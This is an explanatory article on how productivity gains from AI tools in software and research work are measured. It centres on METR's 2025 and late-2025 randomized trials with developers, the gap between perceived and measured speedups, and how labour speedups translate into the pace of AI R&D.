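# Measured and self-reported productivity gains from AI in software and research work

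## What a speedup is and how it can be measured

People who write software and do research now use AI tools for much of their daily work, including drafting code, looking for errors, running analyses and summarizing what others have written. How much faster the tools make this work matters to the employers who pay for them and to economists who forecast growth. It also matters at the companies that build AI, because their staff use AI for AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. A large gain there would bring more capable AI sooner. Researchers have tried to measure the gain with experiments, surveys and records of finished work, and their answers differ widely.

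Measured and self-reported speedups can differ even within a single experiment. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit research institute that measures AI capabilities and their effect on AI R&D, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. Judging work they had just done, the developers believed AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, but it had raised it by 19% (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

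### The missing comparison

Anyone who says that AI made a task faster is comparing the time the task took with the time it would have taken without AI. The worker observes only the first. Repeating the task without AI would not reveal the second, because the worker would already know the solution. So the worker guesses, perhaps from memories of similar tasks or from how tiring the work felt. Such a guess, given in a survey or interview, is a self-report.

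A randomized trial gets around the problem by comparing groups of tasks. Researchers randomly choose which tasks (or which people) may use AI. No task is done both ways, but with enough of them the two groups should be alike in everything except AI, so the difference between their average times estimates AI's average effect. This average doesn't show whether AI helped a particular developer on a particular task.

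### Time change and speedup

Two numbers describe the same result, and people often confuse them. The *time change* is the percentage by which a task takes longer or shorter with AI than without it. The *speedup* is the time without AI divided by the time with AI, so that 2x means half the time and anything below 1x means slower work. To get from one to the other:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{time change}}$$

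A task that takes 18% less time has a speedup of 1/0.82, or about 1.22x, and one that takes 19% more time has a speedup of 1/1.19, or about 0.84x. The developers in METR's trial thought their speedup from AI was 1.25x, but it was actually 0.84x, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5.

The speedup grows faster as more time is saved. Cutting the time by 50% gives 2x, by 90% gives 10x and by 95% gives 20x, so going from 90% to 95% doubles the speedup, as does going from 0% to 50%. The phrase "50% faster" is also ambiguous. It can mean half the time, which is 2x, or 50% more work per hour, which is 1.5x. Becker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that calling their own figure a speedup or slowdown is "a mild abuse of language", since those words refer to rates and the figure is a change in time.

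### Speed and value

Even an accurate speedup estimate may be a poor measure of how much more a worker gets done, because people change what they work on when some tasks start taking less time. METR, which surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for some data. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, but it is not very important to the project.

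For example, suppose the researcher works 40 hours a week and the dashboard would take 40 hours to build by hand. Nobody would spend a week on it, so without AI it would never exist. With AI it takes 2 hours, a speedup of 20x. The other 38 hours go to ordinary research, which AI does not speed up in this example. Doing all of that week's work by hand would take 38 + 40 = 78 hours, so the speedup for the whole week is 78/40, or 1.95x.

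The *value gain* is how many times more valuable the worker's total output is with AI. If an hour of ordinary research is worth one unit, a week without AI yields 40 units. If the dashboard is worth a tenth as much as 40 hours of ordinary research, it adds 4 units to the 38 from the rest of the week. The week with AI then yields 42 units, and the value gain is 42/40, or 1.05x. The researcher could truthfully report being 20 times faster, or nearly twice as fast, even though the value of their output rose by only 5%.

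The one-tenth value is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Kwa (2026), in an analysis of code output at the AI company Anthropic, considers code that AI speeds up more than 20-fold, that nobody would have written before, and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. In the example, a value of 5% gives a gain of 1.00x, meaning the dashboard adds nothing, and a value of 20% gives 1.15x.

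AI changes which tasks people choose to do, so METR (2026) distinguishes the speedup on old tasks (what a person would have done before AI) from the speedup on new tasks (what the person does with AI). Under some simplifying assumptions, the value gain lies between the two. For example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (changes to a program, packaged for a colleague to review), each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now finishes eight pull requests. With AI, the old day's work would take 6 hours instead of 8, a speedup of 1.33x. The new day's work takes 8 hours but would have taken 12 without AI, a speedup of 1.5x. If the value of a day is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, the value gain is 1.41x.

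The bounds are close together here, but they spread as the change in time per task grows. When a pull request that used to take five hours takes one, the same method gives 1.67x on old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on new tasks. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show that for tasks a person never did before AI and now does often, the new-task speedup can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor. They call these "Cadillac tasks". One of them began building personal apps once an AI model could produce a working one on the first attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain, but he had written almost no such software before, which suggests that he did not value it much relative to the effort.

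The bounds depend on people knowing where AI helps and choosing their tasks well. That is hard to take for granted after METR's 2025 trial, and METR acknowledges that the order could reverse in practice. Speed gains can also understate gains in value if AI lets someone do important work they couldn't do before. Still, speed gains usually seem to overstate gains in value. In METR's survey, the median worker reported a 3x gain in speed but a 1.4x to 2x gain in value, depending on the wording of the question.

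### From one worker to a whole company

A company that wants to know how much AI helps its research needs a measure that covers everything its staff do, including meetings, reading and thinking. The *labour speedup* is the factor by which all staff would have to work faster, without AI, to match what they achieve with it. Writers on AI R&D also call it serial labor acceleration or researcher uplift. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) defines a 4x labour speedup as one where Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, without tiring.

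This is a demanding standard. Suppose a researcher spends half their time coding and AI makes the coding instantaneous. If the researcher keeps to the same mix of tasks, the other half still takes as long as before, so the work as a whole goes only twice as fast. A 20x speedup on some piece of code can therefore occur alongside a labour speedup well below 2x.

AI can provide a gain in parallel labour, which is like having more staff, or in serial labour, which is like having the existing staff work faster. A tenfold serial gain is worth more than a tenfold parallel gain, because ten people have to explain things to one another and cannot share out a chain of experiments in which each depends on the result of the one before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a serial gain of 10x to a time warp bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days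 for every day outside. A manager who says that AI is "like having ten engineers" may therefore be describing a labour speedup of much less than 10x.

The *overall pace* is the rate at which a field or company makes progress. It depends on computing power and other inputs as well as labour. AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, so a researcher who works faster may just spend more time waiting for machines.

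To work out how much a labour speedup adds to the pace, economists commonly use a Cobb–Douglas function, in which output depends on two inputs raised to powers that sum to one:

$$Y = L^{a} \times C^{1-a}$$

Here $L$ is labour, $C$ is computing power and $a$ is the weight of labour. Doubling both inputs doubles output, and doubling only one of them gives less. With equal weights, a labour speedup of 4x and no change in computing power, output rises by a factor of $4^{0.5} \times 1^{0.5} = 2$. In this case, the labour speedup is the square of the research speedup, and Cotra uses this relationship to infer how much faster researchers must be working from how much faster AI is improving. Redwood Research puts the weight of labour at 0.55, which turns the same 4x into about 2.1x, but treats anything from 0.3 to 0.7 as plausible, which gives a range of 1.5x to 2.6x.

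AI progress would speed up even less, because some of it comes from training models on more computing power rather than from better research. Redwood Research attributes about a third of progress to that source, which brings the 4x down to roughly 1.75x. All of this assumes that extra labour can partly make up for scarce computing power. If neither could replace the other, as with the left and right shoes in Kwa's comparison, a faster researcher would add nothing once computing power ran short.

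### Four kinds of evidence

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) sorts studies of programmers into three kinds, based on what programmers report, how they perform on controlled tasks and what they ship. Claims about the pace of a whole field can also draw on a fourth kind of evidence, the final output that the work is meant to produce.

Randomized trials give the best evidence of cause and effect, but only for the people and tasks in them. When METR (2026) repeated its trial in late 2025, some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and others did not submit some tasks for the same reason. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. It is also hard to time a task when a developer does something else while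 an AI agent works on it.

Self-reports are easy to collect and can cover a whole job, including work that isn't recorded in any database. But they depend on a comparison with how the same work would have gone without AI, which workers cannot observe. Unless the question is worded very carefully, some respondents will also answer about speed and others about value.

Work records are the data that work leaves behind, such as merged code, review times and software releases. They can cover thousands of people and do not depend on anyone's memory. But the counts can rise when productivity does not. Becker and colleagues point out that AI may lead developers to write longer code that does the same thing, or to split one change into several. People who adopt AI early may also have been more productive to begin with.

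Measures of final output, such as how capable a company's new models are, avoid most of this. The main example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But output alone does not show whether a faster pace comes from AI, more computing power or more staff.

### The trials of 2022–2024

Early experiments on AI and programming mostly found gains. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, recruited 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write the same simple web server, some with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and some without. Those who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without. Peng and colleagues call this "55.8% faster", but it is 55.8% less time, which is a speedup of about 2.26x. Their confidence interval of 21% to 89% less time corresponds to speedups of 1.27x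 to about 9x. The participants estimated the gain at only 35%, so workers do not always guess too high. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied developers doing their regular jobs. They combined trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer, covering 4,867 developers, that randomized who got Copilot or who got it first. Developers who used it completed 26% more tasks a week, counted as pull requests, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 46%. If the pull requests stayed the same size, 26% more of them means about 21% less time on each. Neither result can be carried over to the tools of 2026, because both studies tested code completion, in which the software suggests the next few lines as the programmer types, and not today's agents. Borg, Hewett and colleagues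 (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, class code completion as the first of three generations of coding assistants, followed by chat and then by autonomous agents that plan, carry out and check a whole task themselves.

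## METR's 2025 trial of experienced open-source developers

METR's 2025 trial compared how long developers took to complete real tasks on their own projects with and without AI. The developers defined each task before knowing whether they could use AI on it. METR designed the trial to avoid two problems with those of 2022–2024. Some had set programmers an artificial task, as Peng and colleagues did, and others had counted pull requests, which can increase without anyone getting more done.

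### How the trial worked

The 16 developers contributed regularly to large open-source projects, where contributors review one another's changes. The projects included scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The projects were on average about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The average developer had worked on their project for five years and made about 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes).

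Each developer listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs or adding features. METR asked them to split large tasks into pieces of two hours or less where they could. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI on the task. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The average task took two hours.

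On tasks where METR allowed AI, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. On the other tasks they could not use generative AI, though they could use search engines. Most used Cursor Pro when AI was allowed. It is a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. METR paid for the subscriptions and gave each developer basic training in a half-hour call. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available when they did most of the work, in February and March 2025.

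METR paid the developers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task, which might have led them to split tasks into smaller pieces or lower their standards.

The developers recorded their own times in two parts, one for the work up to the first pull request and one for any changes a reviewer then asked for. Only active work counted, so a developer who waited three days for a review and then spent 20 minutes on corrections recorded 20 minutes for the second part. Most also recorded their screens, which let METR check the times and whether the developers had followed the rule about AI.

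### Estimating the effect

The simplest estimate, the ratio of average times, is that tasks took 34% longer when AI was allowed. But the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group happened to be slightly harder, by a margin that could easily arise by chance. Before the assignment, the developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 crudely corrects for this difference and reduces the estimated slowdown to about 22%.

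Becker and colleagues made the correction with a regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\mathrm{AI}_i + \delta \log F_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $\mathrm{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, $F_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affected the time. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of AI on tasks with the same forecast, and the proportional change in time is $e^{\beta} - 1$. The estimate of $\beta$ was about 0.17, which means tasks took about 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

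The regression uses logarithms, so a 30-minute task counts about as much as a three-hour one. A manager may care more about total hours, which depend more on long tasks. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed METR's public data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on which kind of average is being estimated.

The trial provides very little evidence of how often AI helped, because nobody did the same task both with and without it. Lijo calculates that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. If the figure was 82%, AI saved a little time on most tasks and added a lot on the rest.

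The 19% slowdown is also the effect of being allowed to use AI, which differs slightly from the effect of using it. In the recordings that METR examined closely, developers used no AI on 16% of the tasks where it was allowed, and they used it in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was not. Both behaviors make the two groups more alike, so they could shrink the measured effect but could not turn a speedup into a slowdown.

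### What the developers and the experts expected

METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. They read a detailed description of the trial and could earn up to $50 for an accurate prediction, though about a third could earn up to $100. The developers gave one more estimate after the trial ended.

| | Time change | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64x |
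| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% (+2% to +39%) | 0.84x (0.98x to 0.72x) |

The developers' estimate afterwards differed from METR's measurement by 39 percentage points. This gap is a firmer finding than the slowdown itself. If the true effect were at the bottom of the interval, the slowdown would be a negligible 2%, but the developers would still have been wrong by 22 points.

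The developers forecast how long individual tasks would take fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times in both groups. They could also roughly rank tasks by how well they suited AI, although they overestimated how much time it would save overall. On tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, it did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank.

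### Where the time went

METR had people label what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, to within about ten seconds. After discarding recordings that were broken, involved cheating or didn't match the reported times, it had 74 tasks to compare. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it, and were idle somewhat more often.

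Developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and about 4% waiting for it. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that would be about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 of waiting. Faster models would therefore have removed only part of the slowdown.

These shares may not describe the tasks with the largest slowdowns. METR had the shorter videos labelled first, and Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, reports from correspondence with the researchers that many of those tasks are missing from the labelled set. The labelled recordings are therefore better evidence about how AI changed ordinary short tasks than about what went wrong on long ones.

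### Likely and unlikely causes

Becker and colleagues used recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks to examine 21 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown.

| Judgement | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Likely to contribute | Overoptimism about AI; familiarity with the code; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; knowledge of the project that nobody has written down |
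| Unclear | Overuse of AI because of the trial; unrepresentative tasks; AI widening the scope of tasks; the order of tasks; which developers took part; trading speed for ease; weaker first drafts; poor skill with AI; waiting for output; failure to get the most out of the models |
| Unlikely to contribute | Unfamiliar editor; cheating or too little use of AI; unfinished tasks; choice of outcome measure; choice of statistical method; outdated models |

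Any explanation of the slowdown has to include the developers' overoptimism about AI. They were free to work without it whenever it got in the way, yet they kept using it. If they had known it was slowing them down and had cared only about speed, the slowdown should have been close to zero.

Developers' familiarity with their tasks is the explanation for the slowdown with the most direct support. Partway through the trial, METR began asking developers to rate how much experience they had with each kind of task. The slowdown was larger on tasks where they had a lot of experience, and also on tasks where they expected to need little documentation. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves or shares code) thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another, who maintained a specialised part of a project, saw no way for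 an agent to do better there.

Much of the AI's output was not good enough for these projects. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI code they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before throwing the code away and writing it by hand. The projects' age made this worse, because experienced contributors know a lot about them that isn't written down. One developer pointed to a line that had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions, information the model had no access to.

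These findings only suggest possible causes. The trial randomly assigned whether developers could use AI, but not how familiar the tasks were or how large the projects were. With 246 tasks split into small groups and 21 possible causes examined, some differences will appear by chance, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of them.

### Objections to the result

Sixteen developers is a small sample, but METR assigned tasks rather than people to the two conditions, so each developer's tasks with AI can be compared with the same developer's tasks without it. Tasks done by one person are not fully independent, so *Effect of AI on programming productivity* (Reinhart, 2025), a guide to the public data for statistics students, suggests a model that allows for differences between developers. Becker and colleagues tried several ways of allowing for this dependence. Most gave similar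 intervals, though one that resampled developers as well as tasks gave a somewhat wider one. Because the interval starts at +2%, widening it slightly could make it include zero. The trial is therefore moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers, and much stronger evidence that it did not save them the 20% of their time they believed it had.

The result of a similar trial with other people is even harder to predict. A re-analysis on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, treats METR's result as one draw from many possible trials and borrows estimates from medicine and economics of how much trials differ. It gives a 66% to 79% probability that the average effect across such trials is a slowdown. Using one of the sets of economic trials as a guide, the average could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more. That range is wide almost entirely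 because of the borrowed estimates, which are needed because a single trial can't show how much trials vary. The re-analysis barely changes the estimate for METR's own developers, so it gives little reason to doubt the 19% slowdown measured there, but good reason not to quote that figure as the effect of AI on programmers in general.

Critics also argued that the developers had too little practice with AI tools. Nearly all had used tools like ChatGPT, most of them for tens or hundreds of hours, but only 44% had used Cursor before. If inexperience was slowing them down, they should have improved with practice, but there was no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI-allowed tasks made little difference to the measured slowdown, and developers who already knew Cursor were slowed about as much as those who didn't.

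The trial has almost no data on developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. At first only one developer seemed to have that much, and that person was about 25% faster with AI. After the paper appeared online, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. This developer had been slower with AI, and the average effect for the two is roughly zero. The trial is therefore evidence against a quick learning curve, but it does not show whether someone with several hundred hours of practice would have been faster with AI.

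Some developers may also have used AI more than they normally would because they knew what the trial was about. In the exit survey, those responsible for 70 of the tasks said they had used AI as normal, while the rest said they had been experimenting or using it as much as possible. Newman notes that the first group was slowed less but still did not work faster with AI. Overuse may therefore explain part of the slowdown.

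METR also agrees that the developers' unusual familiarity with their code limits where the result applies. Few programmers work mostly on million-line projects that they have known for five years, with reviewers who insist on tests, documentation and a consistent style. Less experienced developers gained more in the company trials that Cui and colleagues combined, which is consistent with METR's result. The setting is still somewhat relevant to forecasting AI R&D, because that work includes expert work on large, familiar codebases as well as small throwaway experiments, which suit AI much better.

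The developers picked the tasks themselves before the random assignment, so their choices cannot have biased the comparison. The choices did affect which work the trial covers, because the tasks were somewhat shorter than usual and left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs. Because the developers fixed their tasks in advance, the result also would not include any gain from switching to new kinds of work.

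After each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, the developers chose the order in which to do their tasks. They could have saved the tasks without AI for when they had the most energy, which would have made those tasks go faster. Nobody reported doing this, but METR could not rule it out. The developers also knew which tasks allowed AI, so they may have worked harder without it to prove that they could manage. That extra effort should have faded as the novelty wore off, but Newman points out that there was no such fading.

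Hourly pay gave the developers no reason to hurry. This was true with and without AI, so it would affect the comparison only if it changed how they used AI, for instance by making them more comfortable waiting while the model worked. The extra idle time in the recordings is consistent with this. A trial that paid by the task could test it, but would introduce the problems METR wanted to avoid.

METR read the pull requests and saw little difference in quality between work done with AI allowed and without it, so better code does not seem to have made up for the lost time. Corrections after review took 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Extra work does not seem to explain the slowdown either. The developers wrote more lines of code with AI, but this difference could also be due to chance, and those who said AI had led them to do more than planned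 were slowed less than the others, the opposite of what would be expected if extra work were the cause.

Lijo offers a way to work out how much better the code would have to be to justify the lost time. The method divides the minutes lost per task by the number of mistakes avoided per task, and the tool is worth using if a mistake takes longer than that to fix. On a task that takes 110 minutes without AI, a 19% slowdown adds about 21 minutes. If AI had prevented five mistakes in every hundred tasks, it would have been worth using only if a mistake took more than 21/0.05 = 420 minutes, or seven hours, to fix. METR relied on the projects' own reviewers to keep quality consistent, so nobody knows how many mistakes AI prevented, and the number may be zero or negative.

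The developers did not finish 13 tasks they had agreed to complete, 7 without AI and 6 with it. They deliberately dropped another 24, most often because the task was too hard. If they had abandoned the hardest tasks when they could not use AI, the remaining tasks without AI would have been quicker and the slowdown overstated. But among developers who left nothing undone, the slowdown was 21%. Reviewers had not yet looked at about one task in nine, so METR used averages for the missing correction times. Replacing those averages with extreme values, an hour of corrections for one group and none for the other, gave slowdowns between 14% and 23%.

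### Why the developers thought they were faster

The developers accurately judged how long their work took. The 19% slowdown is based on times they reported themselves, and where METR could check these against recordings, the recorded times gave a slowdown of 25% and the reported times 24%. The developers must therefore have misjudged how long the same work would have taken without AI.

The developers had little chance to discover the slowdown from their own work. Each finished about 15 tasks of very different lengths, roughly half of them with AI. METR needed all 246 tasks to get a confidence interval of +2% to +39% for the change in completion time. With a sixteenth of the data, the interval would be about four times as wide on the logarithmic scale, running from roughly 36% less time to 121% more. Even a developer who carefully studied their own records could not have told a 20% saving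 from a 20% loss. This explains why months of experience did not correct the developers' beliefs. It does not explain why those beliefs favored AI to begin with, since noise alone would have produced errors in both directions.

The developers may have kept their original expectations. They forecast a 24% time saving and later reported 20%, as you would expect if they had learned little in between. The exit survey asked for a single number covering the whole trial, so they had to sum up many tasks from memory. But developers with no prior expectation might have given the same answer for other reasons, and METR had no such group for comparison.

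The developers may instead have mistaken ease for speed. One told METR that working with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference in effort. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), by Burelli, Calefato and colleagues, gives the idea some support. Students in Italy and Denmark programmed with and without AI while sensors tracked their brain activity, eyes, skin and heart rate. One brain signal in the first task and the rate of blinking in the second suggested that students were less mentally engaged when they used AI. The other signals showed no clear difference, and it is still a guess that lower engagement makes people overestimate their speed.

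People can like a tool that saves them little time. Burelli and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which GitHub Copilot made programmers neither faster nor more successful, yet 79% of them preferred working with it. But people who like a tool do not always say it saves them much time, at least when they are asked about both. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a survey of 2,898 engineers about Copilot, 86% were satisfied while around 60% reported saving less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied but thought they saved only 30 minutes a week.

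Developers may also notice AI's benefits more easily than the time they lose to it. A page of working code that appears in seconds is memorable, while the time lost to rewriting prompts, checking output and getting distracted by Twitter comes in small pieces. The recordings show that developers spent time in all these ways, but not whether they forgot about it when making their estimates.

The wording of the question is a less likely explanation. METR asked how much AI had changed the time it took to complete the issues in the experiment, and gave examples of how to answer. A developer would have had to misread the question to answer about the value of extra work done with AI, or about projects outside the trial.

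Of these explanations, the trial's data best support the lack of a usable comparison. Easier work, prior expectations and unnoticed time losses could each explain why developers overestimated their gains, and perhaps all contributed. To separate these effects, researchers would need to collect estimates and effort ratings after every task and show some developers their results as they worked. Developers do not always overestimate, since the programmers in Peng and colleagues' experiment guessed too low.

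### A result about the tools of early 2025

Becker and colleagues caution against concluding that AI fails to speed up most software developers, or people in other fields. They think it may help a great deal on small new projects and unfamiliar code, and they estimate that a quarter of the developers in the trial were faster with AI. They also say that the same models might be more useful if used differently. Cursor generated only a few thousand tokens (short pieces of text) in a typical use, while other methods would let a model make many attempts and keep the best.

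Above all, they expected the tools to improve. In early tests, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their own could often write the central part of a change to these projects, but they left out tests or documentation or broke the style rules. Better models would need to do only a little more to save a maintainer time. Newman notes that none of the developers had yet adopted Claude Code or Codex. These agents soon changed the way many programmers worked. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, although its repeat of the trial could not reliably measure the change.

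## METR's repeat of the trial in late 2025 and why its result was unreliable

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed the result. METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. Ten had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, some smaller, newer and less mature. The median developer had ten years of experience. The procedure was the same, but METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150. Many developers had also started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

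### What the second trial found

The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks where METR allowed AI, a speedup of 1.22x. The confidence interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, a speedup of 1.04x, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

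Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrects posts claiming that METR's new research had shown an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from only ten developers, and METR considered the data too unreliable to support a conclusion about the size of the effect. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, re-analyzed the public data and estimated that the developers as a whole took about 6% less time with AI.

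Better tools may not account for the whole difference between the 19% slowdown in the first trial and the 18% saving, because the pay and the mix of tasks also changed and six of the original 16 developers were missing. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference either, since the two intervals overlap only between 2% and 9% more time. METR still thinks AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. This view rests partly on conversations with the participants, which are self-reports. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) refers to "material acceleration" from newer models but also calls the trial method "now unreliable".

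### Missing developers and missing tasks

Developers who joined the trial had to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI. More developers than before said they did not want to, even though they could choose the tasks and METR would pay them. METR therefore lost the developers who expected the most from AI. If they were right, the trial underestimates the average gain. The pay cut probably added to this loss, although METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

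Between 30% and 50% of the developers who joined told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. These would tend to be the tasks where AI helps most, so withholding them also makes the measured gain too small.

An illustrative example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 60% on the other three. If the developer submits all ten, the average saving is

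$$\frac{7 \times 5\% + 3 \times 60\%}{10} = 21.5\%$$

If the developer withholds the three tasks that benefit most, even a perfectly run trial would measure a saving of 5%. Adding more developers who behave the same way would narrow the confidence interval around 5% without bringing the estimate closer to 21.5%. Random assignment doesn't help, because it only makes the comparison fair for the tasks that developers submit.

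Leaving out long tasks can hide an even larger saving. One developer told METR about avoiding issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose this developer submits ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves nothing, and withholds one of those long ones. All 11 tasks would take 40 hours without AI and 22 with it, a saving of 45%, but the trial would measure no saving. The 45% matters less if the developer would not have spent 20 hours on the long task without AI.

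The bias depends on developers being able to tell which tasks AI will speed up. They could roughly do this in the first trial, and TFD found a similar pattern in the second. AI cut the time by about 12% on tasks where developers expected it to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on the other tasks. TFD gives no confidence intervals for these figures, so they only weakly support METR's view that the withheld tasks would have shown larger gains.

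A developer's refusal to work without AI is, on its own, weak evidence of a large speedup. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, and said their head would explode if they did too much of it. The comparison could describe lost time, extra effort or both. Some developers may have turned down the second trial partly because they prefer working with AI, as many in the first trial did.

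### Problems with the tasks that developers submitted

METR found other problems that it considered less serious. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on tasks that were going badly, the ones they finished would make working without AI look faster than it is, and the measured gain from AI would be too small. METR adjusts for how long developers expected each task to take, which reduces this bias when they foresaw the difficulty but can't correct for tasks that were unexpectedly hard.

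Differences in quality could bias the result either way. Some developers said their code, or how much they tested and documented it, differed depending on whether they could use AI. If they used AI to write tests they would otherwise have skipped, some of the time they saved went into a better product, so the change in time understates the benefit. If they accepted worse code from AI, the change in time overstates the benefit, because someone may have to fix that code later.

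Agents also made it harder to say how long a task took. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 20 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and works on something unrelated during the 40 minutes the agent needs. If the developer records the whole hour, there is no measured gain, but recording only the 20 minutes gives a speedup of 3x. The second figure is closer to the truth if the developer got as much done in those 40 minutes as in any others, though it is too high if it leaves out the time spent switching between tasks.

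The developers also told METR that agents had led them to shift toward tasks that suit AI. Even an accurate measurement of the time saved on such tasks could overstate the gain in value, as with the dashboard that nobody would have built by hand.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. The missing people, missing tasks and unfinished tasks support this. But the true gain could still be smaller than estimated, because lower-quality work or badly recorded time could have inflated the measured savings. The confidence intervals cover only the uncertainty from having a limited number of tasks, not any of these biases.

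### How much gain could be missing?

TFD also roughly estimates what the trial would have found without the selection effects. The average saving was 6%, and savings differed by seven percentage points between tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour and other tasks. TFD assumes that half of the tasks are missing and that their savings would have been seven points higher, at 13%. Averaging 6% and 13% gives a saving of about 10%.

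The estimate also has to allow for the missing developers. In a model that lets the effect of AI vary by developer, the developer with the largest saving saves 25%. TFD assumes that half of the developers are missing, that they all resemble this one, and that they withheld tasks in the same way. These assumptions put the missing developers' saving at about 28%. Averaging that with the saving for the developers who took part gives roughly the 20% that TFD reports.

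TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favor a large gain. METR reports how many developers withheld some tasks but not how much work they withheld, so nobody knows whether half of the tasks or developers are missing. TFD also tried different ways of dividing the tasks and settled on the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference. AI cannot save an hour on a 40-minute task, so that cutoff may separate tasks by length as much as by how well they suit AI.

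The true saving could be higher than 20%, because the calculation assumes that the missing work resembles the most favorable part of the measured work. If developers withheld tasks that AI cuts from 20 hours to two, a saving of 90%, the trial's data would not show it. The calculation does show that selection could make a true saving of 20% appear as 6%, without any extraordinary assumption about how much AI helps.

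### Other ways to run the experiment

In February 2026 METR listed six other ways to study productivity. Three of them keep the comparison between people working with and without AI:

- **Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay.** Developers who will not give up AI for months may agree to do so for a few days. This would bring back some of the missing people and tasks. A trial this short could not include long projects, though.
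- **Fixed tasks.** METR would choose the tasks, so developers could not withhold the ones that suit AI. They could still refuse to take part, and the tasks would no longer be their own work on projects they know well.
- **Randomizing developers instead of tasks.** Each person would use AI for everything or for nothing, which would make it less tempting to withhold particular tasks. But even more people might refuse, since they could have to give up AI completely. The results would also be less precise, because this design no longer compares each developer with themselves.

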